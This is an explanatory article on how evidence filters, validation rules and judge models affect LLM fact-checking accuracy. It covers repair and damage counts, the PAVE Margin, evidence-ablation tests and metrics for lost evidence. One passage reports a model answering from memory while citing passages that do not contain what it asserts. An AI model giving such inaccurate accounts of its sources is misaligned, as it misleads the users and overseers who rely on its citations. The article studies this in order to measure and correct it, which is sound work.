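# How evidence filters affect the reliability of fact-checking by language models

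## How a language model checks a claim against retrieved evidence

To check whether a claim is true, automated fact-checking software searches for relevant text and returns a label such as "supported" or "refuted", usually with the passages the label is based on. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) divides the work into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and writing a justification. Large language models, programs that learn to read and produce language from huge quantities of text, now do much of this work. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a single model carries out the whole process, from splitting a complex claim into smaller ones to giving the final verdict.

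A language model can also give a prior verdict, which is a verdict based only on what it learned in training, without retrieved evidence. Training data goes out of date and contains mistakes, and nobody can inspect the source of a prior verdict, so most developers have the model read retrieved passages. Many then add safeguards, which correct some errors but cause others. Examples include a filter that removes doubtful passages before the model reads them and a rule that cancels a verdict the model cannot support.

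### From the claim to the final verdict

The basic design has two stages. The system retrieves evidence, then verifies the claim against it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) traces the dominance of this design to a 2018 competition. In the full process, with safeguards included, the system takes a claim and runs a search to gather a pool of candidate evidence. An evidence filter narrows the pool to an evidence packet, which a judge uses to assess the claim. A validation rule then checks the judge's output before the system gives a final verdict.

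*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Establishing the claim takes three passages.

1. Mira founded Acme.
2. Mira was born in Alder.
3. Alder is a city in France.

The search runs the claim, or questions derived from it, against a store of text such as Wikipedia or an archive of web pages. Sparse search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Dense search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how close their lists are to the query's, which catches paraphrases. Hybrid search merges the two rankings. The retrieved passages form the candidate pool, which Pavlíček and colleagues cap at 40 passages per search. The only content word passage 3 shares with the Acme claim is the country, so a search on the claim's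 own wording may miss it. A system that searches in rounds is more likely to find it, because after retrieving passages 1 and 2 it can search for the country Alder is in.

The pool will also hold plenty of other material, perhaps a page on a different Acme or the biography of a different Mira. An evidence filter removes passages or single sentences before the judge reads anything, both to keep out text that is false or off the subject and to shorten the input. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, found that models generally check claims less accurately as the input grows, even when it contains the right evidence.

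Some filters score evidence for relevance and apply a cut-off. The baseline system in *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) keeps the 100 sentences that best match the claim's wording, then narrows them to three with a trained ranking model. Other filters use a language model to judge the evidence. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives the model a question and some evidence and tells it to delete whatever it judges incorrect. If the model can rely only on its memory, it may delete a passage that would have corrected an error in that memory.

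The remaining passages form the evidence packet, which the judge reads. Packets usually have a size limit too. Pavlíček and colleagues allow up to eight passages and 16,000 characters, so even a system without a filter drops some evidence when the pool exceeds those limits. In their design, a passage from a later search can also replace one that the system had already selected.

The judge is the language model that reads the claim and the packet and gives the verdict. Some systems ask it only for a label. Pavlíček and colleagues ask for a structured reply. In addition to giving a label, the judge marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim with a degree of confidence, cites the passages it used, estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers, and writes a justification.

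Those extra fields make validation rules possible. A validation rule is a check that the system applies after the judge has answered, and it can replace the verdict with "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues use four:

- A verdict of supported or refuted stands only if the judge marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with confidence of 0.6 or higher.
- A verdict of supported also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the claim's assertions.
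- Passages that point in opposite directions require a verdict of conflicting evidence, and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- If the claim reports what somebody said or wrote, a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time.

The label that comes out of these checks is the final verdict.

### What the verdicts mean

"Supported" and "refuted" are decisive verdicts, while "not enough information" is an abstention. Some datasets add a fourth label, "conflicting evidence", for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading. The annotation guidelines of Schlichtkrull and colleagues give an example of a misleading claim, that a politician "has never lost an election" when the politician has only run unopposed.

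"Refuted" means that the evidence contradicts the claim, while "not enough information" means that the evidence doesn't settle it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that many fact-checking organisations mark a claim as false when they have merely found no evidence for it, but they required their own annotators to label such claims "not enough evidence", with some room for judgement. For example, one claim held that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. An annotator found a law permitting a shutdown but no announcement of one. The right label was "not enough evidence", because the standard channels for announcements did not publish in English and an untranslated announcement might exist. If the government's announcements normally appeared where the annotator was looking, finding none would be strong evidence against the claim, and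 "refuted" would be right.

Datasets differ on when evidence refutes a claim and when it is insufficient. For example, the claim may be that Shakira is Canadian, and the evidence a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, told annotators to choose "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should not use their own knowledge. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, considered that answer unnatural. They had annotators ask whether the claim would mislead a reader who had seen the evidence, and by that test the Shakira claim is refuted. The AVeriTeC guidelines also allow "refuted". A judge that gives the same answer for the same claim and evidence can therefore be right on one dataset and wrong on another, so comparing abstentions across datasets requires caution.

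In FEVEROUS, a claim with several parts is supported only if there is evidence for every part, but evidence against one part is enough to refute it. AVeriTeC similarly labels a claim "not enough information" if one part is supported and another is undecided, but refuted if one part is refuted and another is undecided. A supported verdict on a claim with several parts therefore no longer holds if the evidence for any one part is removed.

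### When a filter drops the third passage

Suppose a filter scores each Acme passage separately against the claim. Passage 3 states a geographical fact and mentions neither a founder nor a company, so the filter drops it.

The judge now has text saying that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder. Nothing in the packet shows whether Alder is in France, so it justifies neither "supported" nor "refuted". The judge correctly concludes "not enough information" from this evidence, but the answer counts as an error because the reference verdict is "supported". That verdict is based on the whole source, including evidence that the filter left out of the packet.

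If Alder were a real town, the model might instead remember where it is and answer "supported" anyway. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* that a model that depends on its evidence should change its verdict to "not enough information" once the supporting passages are gone. If the model answers from memory, it keeps the correct verdict, and the filter looks harmless even though it deleted a passage the argument needs.

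Dropping passage 1 or passage 2 would also break the argument. The three together form a complete evidence set, a group of reference passages that together are enough to reach the verdict. A claim can have more than one such set. If the store also held an obituary of "Mira, the French-born founder of Acme", that passage would be a complete set on its own, and a filter could delete the other three without harm.

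Pavlíček and colleagues state the condition formally. Let 𝒜 be the collection of complete evidence sets for a claim, and let P be the reference passages in the packet. The packet is complete if P contains every passage of at least one set A in 𝒜 (A ⊆ P). A packet with passages 1 and 2 but not the obituary fails this test, even though its retention rate, the share of valid evidence that survives the filter, is two thirds.

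### Losing a passage and losing a verdict

If the filter keeps all three passages and the judge answers "supported", the verdict is right and the packet justifies it. But no passage supports the claim by itself, since one is about a company, one about a birth and one about a town. A judge could reasonably mark each of them as neutral. Under the rule that requires at least one supporting passage, the system would then replace the right verdict with an abstention.

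A rule that cancels a correct verdict and a filter that removes a necessary passage can both produce "not enough information" on a claim that the evidence supports, but they need different remedies. If the filter removed the passage, the builder has to loosen the filter or search again, because improving the judge's reading won't bring the passage back. More searching doesn't help if a rule cancelled the verdict, since the judge already had the evidence it needed. The builder can see what the rule overturned if the judge's original reply was stored, and can find out what the filter removed only if the pool and the packet were saved separately.

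Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The evidence packet contained a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and it marked the passage as refuting, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule found no supporting passage behind that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". The rule correctly rejected "supported", but the final answer should have been "refuted". A search score would count this case as a success and an accuracy score would count it as a failure, but neither would show that the error occurred between the judge's reasoning and its verdict.

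### The datasets and their reference evidence

To tell whether a filter removed valid evidence, we need a record of which evidence is valid. Datasets provide this record as reference evidence, the passages that human annotators marked as settling a claim. The form of reference evidence varies considerably among the five datasets most relevant here.

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in the introductions of Wikipedia pages, then altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one entity for another. The reference evidence consists of Wikipedia sentences. Some claims have several alternative sets of evidence, each complete on its own, and claims labelled "not enough information" have none.

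FEVER 2.0 keeps the labels and the Wikipedia evidence but adds claims that competing teams designed to make existing systems fail. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes claims that require a chain of facts from linked articles, and others that replace a date with arithmetic, so that "in 2001" becomes "4 years before 2005".

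FEVEROUS has 87,026 claims, on average more than twice as long as FEVER's. Each claim has up to three sets of reference evidence, made up of sentences or table cells from almost anywhere in a Wikipedia article. Annotators also marked the most relevant material for claims labelled "not enough information".

SciFact covers biomedical research. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had annotators with scientific training write 1,409 claims based on citation sentences, in which one article reports the findings of another. An expert wrote negations to obtain refuted claims. The reference evidence consists of "rationales", minimal groups of sentences from a research abstract that together justify the verdict.

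The AVeriTeC dataset contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations investigated. Its reference evidence consists of questions and answers, with the answers backed by web sources, and another annotator had to reach the same verdict from those pairs alone. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), the dataset also includes about 1,000 web articles per claim for systems that do not search the live web.

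Wikipedia-derived claims are convenient to study because the evidence is confined to Wikipedia, many false claims are edited versions of true sentences, and a program can test whether a particular reference sentence is in the evidence packet. Real-world claims lack these advantages. Journalists choose them because they look doubtful, so about six in ten AVeriTeC claims are refuted. Sources disagree about them, and two annotators may use different evidence to check the same claim. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one might record the country's rank in Africa and another the litres consumed per person. A program that compares retrieved text with reference answers therefore has to rely on approximate matches, and it can penalise a system for finding valid evidence that differs from the reference.

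Reference evidence is incomplete even when claims are checked only against Wikipedia, as in the FEVER dataset. FEVER's annotators only had to find enough evidence to settle each claim, and Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on it. In a sample of claims, they found 72% of the evidence that experts with no suggested time limit did. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, the expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that the organisers of the first competition on the dataset later annotated further evidence that the participating systems had retrieved. A packet that contains none of the reference passages may therefore still settle the claim, and a filter can delete valid passages that nobody had marked.

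### Why one accuracy figure hides the loss

Accuracy is the share of claims whose final verdict matches the reference verdict. Suppose a filter is applied to the evidence for 100 claims. For ten claims it removes a misleading passage, and the judge now answers correctly. For six others it removes a necessary passage, and the judge now answers wrongly. Accuracy rises by four percentage points, the same as with a filter that corrects four verdicts and introduces no errors. Corrected verdicts and new errors should therefore be counted separately.

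Much of the valid evidence that a filter deletes has no effect on the verdict. The filter may delete one complete evidence set while another survives, or delete the only one while the model answers correctly from memory, and accuracy does not change in either case. The filter causes errors when it deletes the only complete evidence set for a claim that the model does not already know.

Abstentions distort the accuracy figure further. If a filter deleted every passage, a model that relied only on the retrieved evidence would abstain on every claim, yet it would be right a third of the time on FEVER's test set, because a third of the claims there are labelled "not enough information". Real filters remove less, but a strict one still tends to produce more abstentions, which count as correct on claims with that label and as errors on claims that the evidence settles. Whether accuracy rises or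 falls therefore depends partly on how many claims of each kind the dataset contains.

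## Counting verdicts that flip in each direction

To see how a filter changes verdicts, a builder can run the system on the same claims with and without the filter and compare the results claim by claim. Each claim falls into one of four cells.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the change** | Still right | Damage |
| **Wrong before the change** | Repair | Still wrong |

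The terms "repair" and "damage" come from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). The same table works for any change to a system, such as using a new model, adding a validation rule, or showing passages to a model that had been answering from memory.

Suppose a system is right on 70 of 100 claims, and two different filters each raise this to 75.

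| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 70 | 55 |
| Repairs | 5 | 20 |
| Damages | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong before and after | 25 | 10 |
| Accuracy with the filter | 75% | 75% |

Filter A turns none of the old system's correct verdicts on these claims into wrong ones. Filter B gets 15 claims wrong that the old system got right, which could be serious if, say, most of them are medical. But filter B also has room for improvement that filter A lacks. If the builder can work out what those 15 claims have in common and switch the filter off for them, accuracy rises to 90%.

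Filter B's five points are also more likely to be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the claims that didn't flip and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the others at least as unevenly. That probability is about one in two for 20 against 15, and one in 16 for five against none. Some flips have nothing to do with the change under study. When Pavlíček and colleagues asked the same judge five times with the passages reordered and took the majority verdict, correctness changed on 8% of claims.

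### Why a good judge has more to lose

The counts become easier to compare as rates. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong verdicts that become right, and the damage rate is the share of previously right verdicts that become wrong. Filter B repairs 20 of 30 (67%) and damages 15 of 70 (21%). If *a* is the accuracy before the change, then, as Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows:

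change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × repair rate − *a* × damage rate

For filter B this is 0.30 × 0.67 − 0.70 × 0.21, or a gain of five points. If the same filter were used with a better judge, one that is right on 90 of 100 claims, and the two rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall by almost 13 points, because there would be only ten errors to correct and 90 right verdicts to damage. At these rates, the filter improves accuracy only when the judge's starting accuracy is below about 76%.

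In Zhang's study, 29 models revised their answers without any new evidence. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers and damaged 44 of its 230 right ones, for a gain of 25.5 points. On yes/no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35% of its wrong answers, and it damaged only 5% of its right ones, compared with 19% for the smaller model on mathematics. It still lost 1.1 points because 89% of its original answers were right. A filter that helped a weak judge may therefore harm a strong one, so builders should repeat the count when they upgrade the model.

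### Why evidence moves verdicts both ways

A judge often has a verdict on a claim before it reads any passages. If this prior verdict is wrong and the passages are accurate, following them produces a repair. If the prior verdict is right and the passages are misleading, following them produces a damage. A judge that always followed the passages would produce every possible repair and every possible damage, and one that always ignored them would produce neither. The builder wants a judge that follows only the accurate passages, but the judge has no direct way to distinguish them from the misleading ones.

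Recent models strongly favour the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested models with documents that contradicted facts they might know. When the models had only the document to go on and had given no earlier answer, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. Models resisted the document more when the fact was widely known.

The instructions in the prompt matter too. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked six models 3,629 questions about dated news events and gave them a true passage, a false one, or one that didn't contain the answer. The task is question answering rather than claim checking, but it involves the same conflict between memory and text. One prompt told the models to use both sources and give the answer they believed correct. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the false passage's answer 42.7% of the time for events before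 its training cutoff and 92.0% of the time for later events, which it could rarely answer from memory.

A second prompt told the models to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. On the older events, this prompt made the results much worse. With false passages, o4-mini switched to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on six. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, and almost all of the lost correct answers became abstentions. Builders should count false answers and needless abstentions separately because they harm users in different ways.

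The request for a check probably didn't cause the false answers. On the most recent 902 questions, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check produced even more of them in all five models that Lai and Huang tried it on. On older events, warning the models about misleading passages and telling them to prefer their own knowledge recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers that the second prompt had displaced. Accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the first prompt's. The warning helped less on recent events, where o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time. Fact-checkers often deal with recent events, so they can't rely on a model's own knowledge to protect it from misleading passages.

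### PAVE: testing right and wrong prior verdicts separately

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, from June 2026, measures this conflict on claims with a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation). The model first gives its verdict on each claim several times without evidence. It counts as confident about a claim if all these verdicts are the same, and as uncertain otherwise. Each claim then falls into one of four states, depending on whether the model is confident or uncertain and whether its prior verdict is right or wrong.

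The model then reads evidence that goes against its prior verdict. If the prior verdict was wrong, the evidence is accurate, and the correction rate (CR) is the share of these claims that the model now gets right. If the prior verdict was right, the evidence is misleading, and the persistence rate (PR) is the share that the model still gets right. CR is therefore a repair rate under accurate evidence, and 1 − PR is a damage rate under misleading evidence. The study calls the difference between them the Margin:

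Margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1

A judge that always follows the passages has a CR of 1 and a PR of 0, so its Margin is zero. A judge that always ignores them also has a Margin of zero. Only a judge that distinguishes accurate evidence from misleading evidence gets a high positive Margin.

PAVE has two test sets. The counterfactual set draws on 10,866 claims from the fact-checking collections QuanTemp, PolitiFact and Snopes. GPT-4o produced the misleading evidence by taking real passages and either swapping key entities or rewriting the passage to contradict the original. Most models resisted the swaps better than the rewrites. The temporal set contains 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, which are later than the training data of every model tested. It includes only claims that the models got wrong without evidence, so it measures only whether models correct wrong verdicts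 when given evidence.

The study tested seven models, all now well behind the best available. The table gives their results on the counterfactual set as percentages of all claims. The last column applies the Margin formula to all of a model's claims together, using the study's before-and-after rates.

| Model | Right with no evidence | Still right after misleading evidence | Still wrong after accurate evidence | Margin as published | Margin over all claims |
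|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 45.1% | 20.3% | +0.235 | +0.137 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 60.0% | 33.0% | 19.1% | +0.085 | +0.072 |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 20.8% | 27.0% | −0.004 | +0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 44.7% | 8.4% | −0.115 | −0.172 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 9.1% | 62.0% | −0.190 | −0.111 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 25.3% | 26.6% | −0.521 | −0.331 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 18.8% | 25.7% | −0.661 | −0.356 |

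DeepSeek-v3 did best and Llama3-8B worst. Misleading evidence overturned 69% of Llama3-8B's right verdicts, while accurate evidence corrected only 34% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-32B was right on 87.7% of the claims from memory, by far the highest score, but on only 44.7% after reading misleading evidence. DeepSeek-v3 scored more than 23 points lower from memory but about the same after reading misleading evidence, so choosing Qwen3-32B for its memory would have brought no benefit in that case. Qwen3-32B's persistence rate on confident claims also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 2 for DeepSeek-v3.

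The two Margin columns differ because the published figure is the sum of two Margins, one for confident claims and one for uncertain ones. DeepSeek-v3's +0.235, for example, is 0.1245 plus 0.1104. The sum can range from −2 to +2, whereas the formula's result lies between −1 and +1. The sum also gives the two groups equal weight, although DeepSeek-v3 was uncertain about only 7% of the claims. When Margin is computed over all claims together, Qwen3-32B drops below Mistral-7B, and Phi-4 moves from just below zero to just above it.

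All seven models corrected a larger share of their uncertain errors than of their confident ones. DeepSeek-v3, for example, corrected 67% of its uncertain errors and 41% of its confident ones. The effect of confidence on correct verdicts was less consistent. DeepSeek-v3 kept 72% of its confident correct verdicts and 44% of its uncertain ones, but Qwen3-32B kept a slightly larger share of its uncertain correct verdicts than of its confident ones.

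A model's profile on one set of claims is also a poor guide to its profile on another. With accurate evidence, Llama3-8B was wrong on under 3% of the temporal claims and Gemini-2.5-flash on 74%, almost the reverse of their ranking on the counterfactual set. Since every temporal claim is true, a model that answers "supported" whenever the passage is on the right subject would score as well as one that reads carefully. The study also tested two of the models on 3,000 public health claims with more than two possible labels. There, Llama3-8B's published-style Margin was −0.007 instead of −0.661, mostly because it corrected 74% of its confident errors rather than 31%. Builders should therefore test candidate judges on the kind of claims they expect to check.

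### What the Margin leaves out

PAVE excludes claims on which the model declines to give a prior verdict, and its main test allows only "supported" and "refuted". In practice, abstaining may be a judge's best response to a suspicious passage, but the main test can't distinguish a judge that would abstain from one that would accept the passage.

The misleading evidence is artificial too. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 passages and found that 88% gave the intended misleading signal. The rest could make a model look more resistant than it is. In one of the study's examples, entity swapping turns a passage about American strikes in Yemen in March 2025 into one about strikes in Oman in March 2026. The new passage describes a different event, so it hardly contradicts the original. Real misleading documents can be subtler. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) presents a fact-checking dataset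 built around misleading retrievals. Some of its documents are partly true, so recognizing them as misleading takes some reasoning. Such documents generally lowered accuracy below what the systems achieved with no evidence.

The biggest omission is how often misleading evidence turns up. Suppose that each evidence packet is either accurate or misleading, that accurate packets never damage a right verdict, and that misleading ones never repair a wrong one. On the PAVE figures, Qwen3-32B repairs its verdict on about 4 claims in 100 when given accurate packets, while misleading packets damage its verdict on 43. Showing it evidence would raise its accuracy only if fewer than about 8% of packets were misleading. For DeepSeek-v3 the limit is about 45%. Mistral-7B would gain even if 80% of packets were misleading, despite its negative Margin, because it has so few right verdicts to lose. These are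 rough estimates, but a builder deciding whether a filter is worth having needs to know the quality of the search results as well as the Margin.

### Using stability to choose between memory and evidence

The PAVE study also proposes a way to choose between the prior verdict and the verdict the model gives after reading evidence. The system runs the model several times with the evidence and several times without it. Each run yields a probability *p* that the claim is true. The method then measures how much the runs disagree, using a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

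JSD = H(average *p*) − average H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H is the entropy, which is highest when *p* is 0.5. Two runs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a JSD of 0.53. Two runs that both give 0.5 have a JSD of zero because they agree, even though the model is undecided in both.

The method subtracts the JSD with evidence from the JSD without it. If the result is at or below a threshold, the evidence has made the model much less consistent, and the system keeps the prior verdict. Otherwise it uses the verdict based on the evidence. The study set the threshold between −0.08 and −0.06 using separate validation data. In one example, the model, working from memory, consistently supported a claim about the graduation rates of students arrested at school, with a JSD of 0.001. A muddled passage raised the JSD to 0.224, so the system ignored the passage and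 kept the prior verdict, which was right.

With five runs of each kind, the method scored between 57% and 63% on six models, with accuracy averaged equally over accurate and misleading evidence. That was the best result on four of them, and on all six it beat a baseline in which the model deletes untrue sentences before answering. Still, random guessing between two labels would score 50%, and the method needs ten model calls per claim. It also depends on misleading evidence making the model's verdicts vary between runs, so it will treat a false passage as reliable if the passage produces the same wrong verdict every time.

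### Verdicts that don't move when the evidence is gone

The opposite failure is a verdict that stays the same after its evidence is removed. In September 2026, Deng and colleagues published fact-ablated evaluation, which measures this failure. A model reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict, and cites the sentences that justify it. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds. They use only claims with a reference verdict of "supported" or "refuted". Once the evidence is gone, the model should abstain. Abstaining counts as an error on these claims, so a fall in accuracy is the desired result.

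If *a*₀ is accuracy before any deletion and *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the accuracies after each round, the three measures are:

- Immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, the share of the initial accuracy lost after one deletion.
- End-state retention = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀, the share lost after all four. Despite the name, a high value means that little accuracy remains.
- Ideal offset = 1 − the average of *a*₁ to *a*₄, which is highest when accuracy drops at once and stays down.

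The results on FEVER, as percentages, were as follows. The last two rows are versions of Llama-3.1-8B with further training.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
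| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 99.99 | 99.7 |

GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its initial accuracy after losing the sentences it had cited. It may have relied on memory, but the remaining text may also have contained other valid evidence, or the model may have cited the wrong sentences. Later rounds of deletion help separate these explanations. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite kept a quarter of its accuracy after the first deletion and almost none after the fourth, which suggests that much of what it kept at first came from evidence still in the text. Llama-3.1-8B kept a third even after four deletions, which looks much more like memory.

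Checking the citations wouldn't have revealed the problem. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed the retrieved passages so that none of them contained the answers a model remembered. In 35 cases, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory anyway and attached citations, but none of the cited passages contained the value it asserted. An entailment model, which scores whether one text implies another, distinguished these answers from ones based on the passages about as well as chance. Deleting the evidence and asking again is slower, but it directly tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence.

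### Training a judge to depend on its evidence

Deng and colleagues propose a remedy called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), a training method that uses each training claim twice. The first example includes all the text and trains the model to give the reference verdict and cite the evidence. The second leaves out the reference evidence and trains the model to abstain and cite nothing. Because FEVER's annotators did not mark every valid sentence, some evidence could remain in the second example, and abstaining would then be wrong. To reduce this risk, the researchers had three other models look for further evidence and added to the reference evidence the sentences that a majority picked.

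Standard fine-tuning, which uses only the first kind of example, was slightly more accurate than REAL on FEVER (96.2% against 95.7%). But its immediate sensitivity was only 10.8%, worse than the original model's. Accuracy alone would have favoured a model that rarely responded when its evidence was removed. The comparison is a little unfair to standard fine-tuning, because the researchers excluded claims labelled "not enough information", leaving the model no examples of abstention to learn from. It still shows that the gain in sensitivity comes from the second kind of example.

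Although REAL's training used only FEVER, its tendency to abstain carried over to other datasets. Immediate sensitivity was above 92% on SciFact, on a set of climate claims and on a set of COVID-19 claims. Accuracy was within about a point of standard fine-tuning on SciFact and the COVID-19 claims, but on the climate claims it was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for standard fine-tuning. The climate set consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and Deng and colleagues suggest that models rely more on memory there. If so, the evidence alone didn't justify some of the correct answers that REAL lost.

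This matters when choosing a filter, because a judge that answers from memory can hide the loss of necessary evidence. A judge trained with REAL will usually abstain when that evidence is missing, so the deletion shows up as a damage. REAL makes verdicts easier to justify but more vulnerable to an overly strict filter. Judges without such training also vary in how much they rely on memory, and those that Pavlíček and colleagues tested still decided some claims with the annotated evidence withheld.

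### Deleted evidence and altered evidence

A November 2026 study compares the effects of missing and misleading text directly. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, took 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then corrupted the articles in four ways:

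- deleting random sentences
- deleting the sentences most similar to the claim
- altering details in the sentences most similar to the claim
- replacing sentences with unrelated ones in the same language

Each corruption affected either 40% or 70% of the sentences it targeted. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then judged the claims.

Altering details reduced accuracy the most. Llama's reported accuracy in English was 80.0% with the original articles. It fell to 55.8% when Shah deleted 40% of the most similar sentences, and to 22.1% when Shah altered 40% of them instead. In German, it fell from 70.5% to 49.5% when Shah randomly deleted 40% of the sentences, but only to 66.8% when Shah replaced the same share with unrelated sentences. With the original articles, Llama's accuracy was only 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian. Translating the claims into English raised these figures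 to 64.2% and 50.5%.

However, the reported accuracy seems to be close to the share of claims that the model labelled "refuted", whether or not that was right. Shah writes that only refuted claims counted towards accuracy, but the percentages fit a total of all 190 claims. In German, the reported 70.5% is 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 of the German claims have a reference verdict of "refuted". Almost all of the English claims have that reference verdict, and none in any of the four languages is "supported".

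When the most relevant sentences are missing, a careful judge should often stop answering "refuted" and abstain. Fact-ablated evaluation rewards that change, but it is counted as a failure in Shah's figures. When someone has altered the sentences, a switch to "supported" would be a real error of judgement, but the reported accuracy doesn't separate such switches from abstentions. Altered text lowered accuracy far more than missing text did, which is some reason to filter it out. But deleting the sentences closest to the claim still lowered Llama's accuracy by 24 points in English, and a filter that mistakes good evidence for bad can delete those same sentences.

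## Measuring how much valid evidence is lost

Repairs and damages show how a filter affects verdicts, but a filter can delete valid evidence without changing any verdict. To measure the loss directly, a builder has to track the reference evidence through the system and record where it drops out.

### Tracing the reference evidence

Tracing requires a dataset with reference evidence and a system that gives every passage an identifier and saves the pool and the packet for each claim. The builder then checks four points in order:

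1. The store. No search can return a passage that the store lacks.
2. The candidate pool. The search missed any reference passage that is in the store but not in the pool.
3. The evidence packet. A filter or the size limit removed any reference passage that is in the pool but not in the packet.
4. The verdict. If the packet holds a complete evidence set and the final verdict is still wrong, the error probably arose in the judge or in a validation rule.

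A system with several filters should save the surviving passages after each one. Otherwise the builder can't tell whether a relevance cut-off or the size limit removed a passage.

FEVER's "not enough information" claims have no reference evidence to trace, so counting repairs and damages is the only way to measure how a filter affects them.

### Retention rate and complete-set recovery

For claim *i*, let Uᵢ be the reference passages in the pool and Pᵢ the reference passages in the packet. Then, adding up over all claims:

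retention rate = Σ|Pᵢ| / Σ|Uᵢ|

The retention rate's denominator includes only evidence that the search found, so the rate measures the filter alone. Suppose annotators marked 250 passages as reference evidence, the search finds 200 of them, and the filter keeps 180. The retention rate is 90%, although only 72% of the reference evidence reaches the judge.

Complete-set recovery applies the completeness test from the Acme example to every claim. With 𝒜ᵢ again standing for the claim's complete evidence sets, Pavlíček and colleagues give each claim a score of one or zero:

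Cᵢ = 1 if A ⊆ Pᵢ for at least one set A in 𝒜ᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The average of Cᵢ is the share of claims with a complete set in the packet. Replacing Pᵢ with Uᵢ gives the share for the pool. If a claim has a complete set in the pool but not in the packet, the filter has left its evidence incomplete.

The two measures can differ widely. A filter that kept only one of the 34 sentences the expert added for the Akshay Kumar claim would retain 3% of them, but the claim would still have a complete set. By contrast, the Acme packet without passage 3 has high retention but no complete set. Retention also gives more weight to claims with many marked passages, so a few claims like the one about Kumar can dominate it.

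### How small losses add up

If a claim needs three passages and a filter keeps each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it keeps all three with probability 0.95³, or 0.857. A filter that loses one passage in 20 therefore leaves about one in seven three-passage sets incomplete. The table gives the share of sets that stay complete at other retention rates, again assuming independent losses.

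| Passages kept | Sets of one | Sets of two | Sets of three | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

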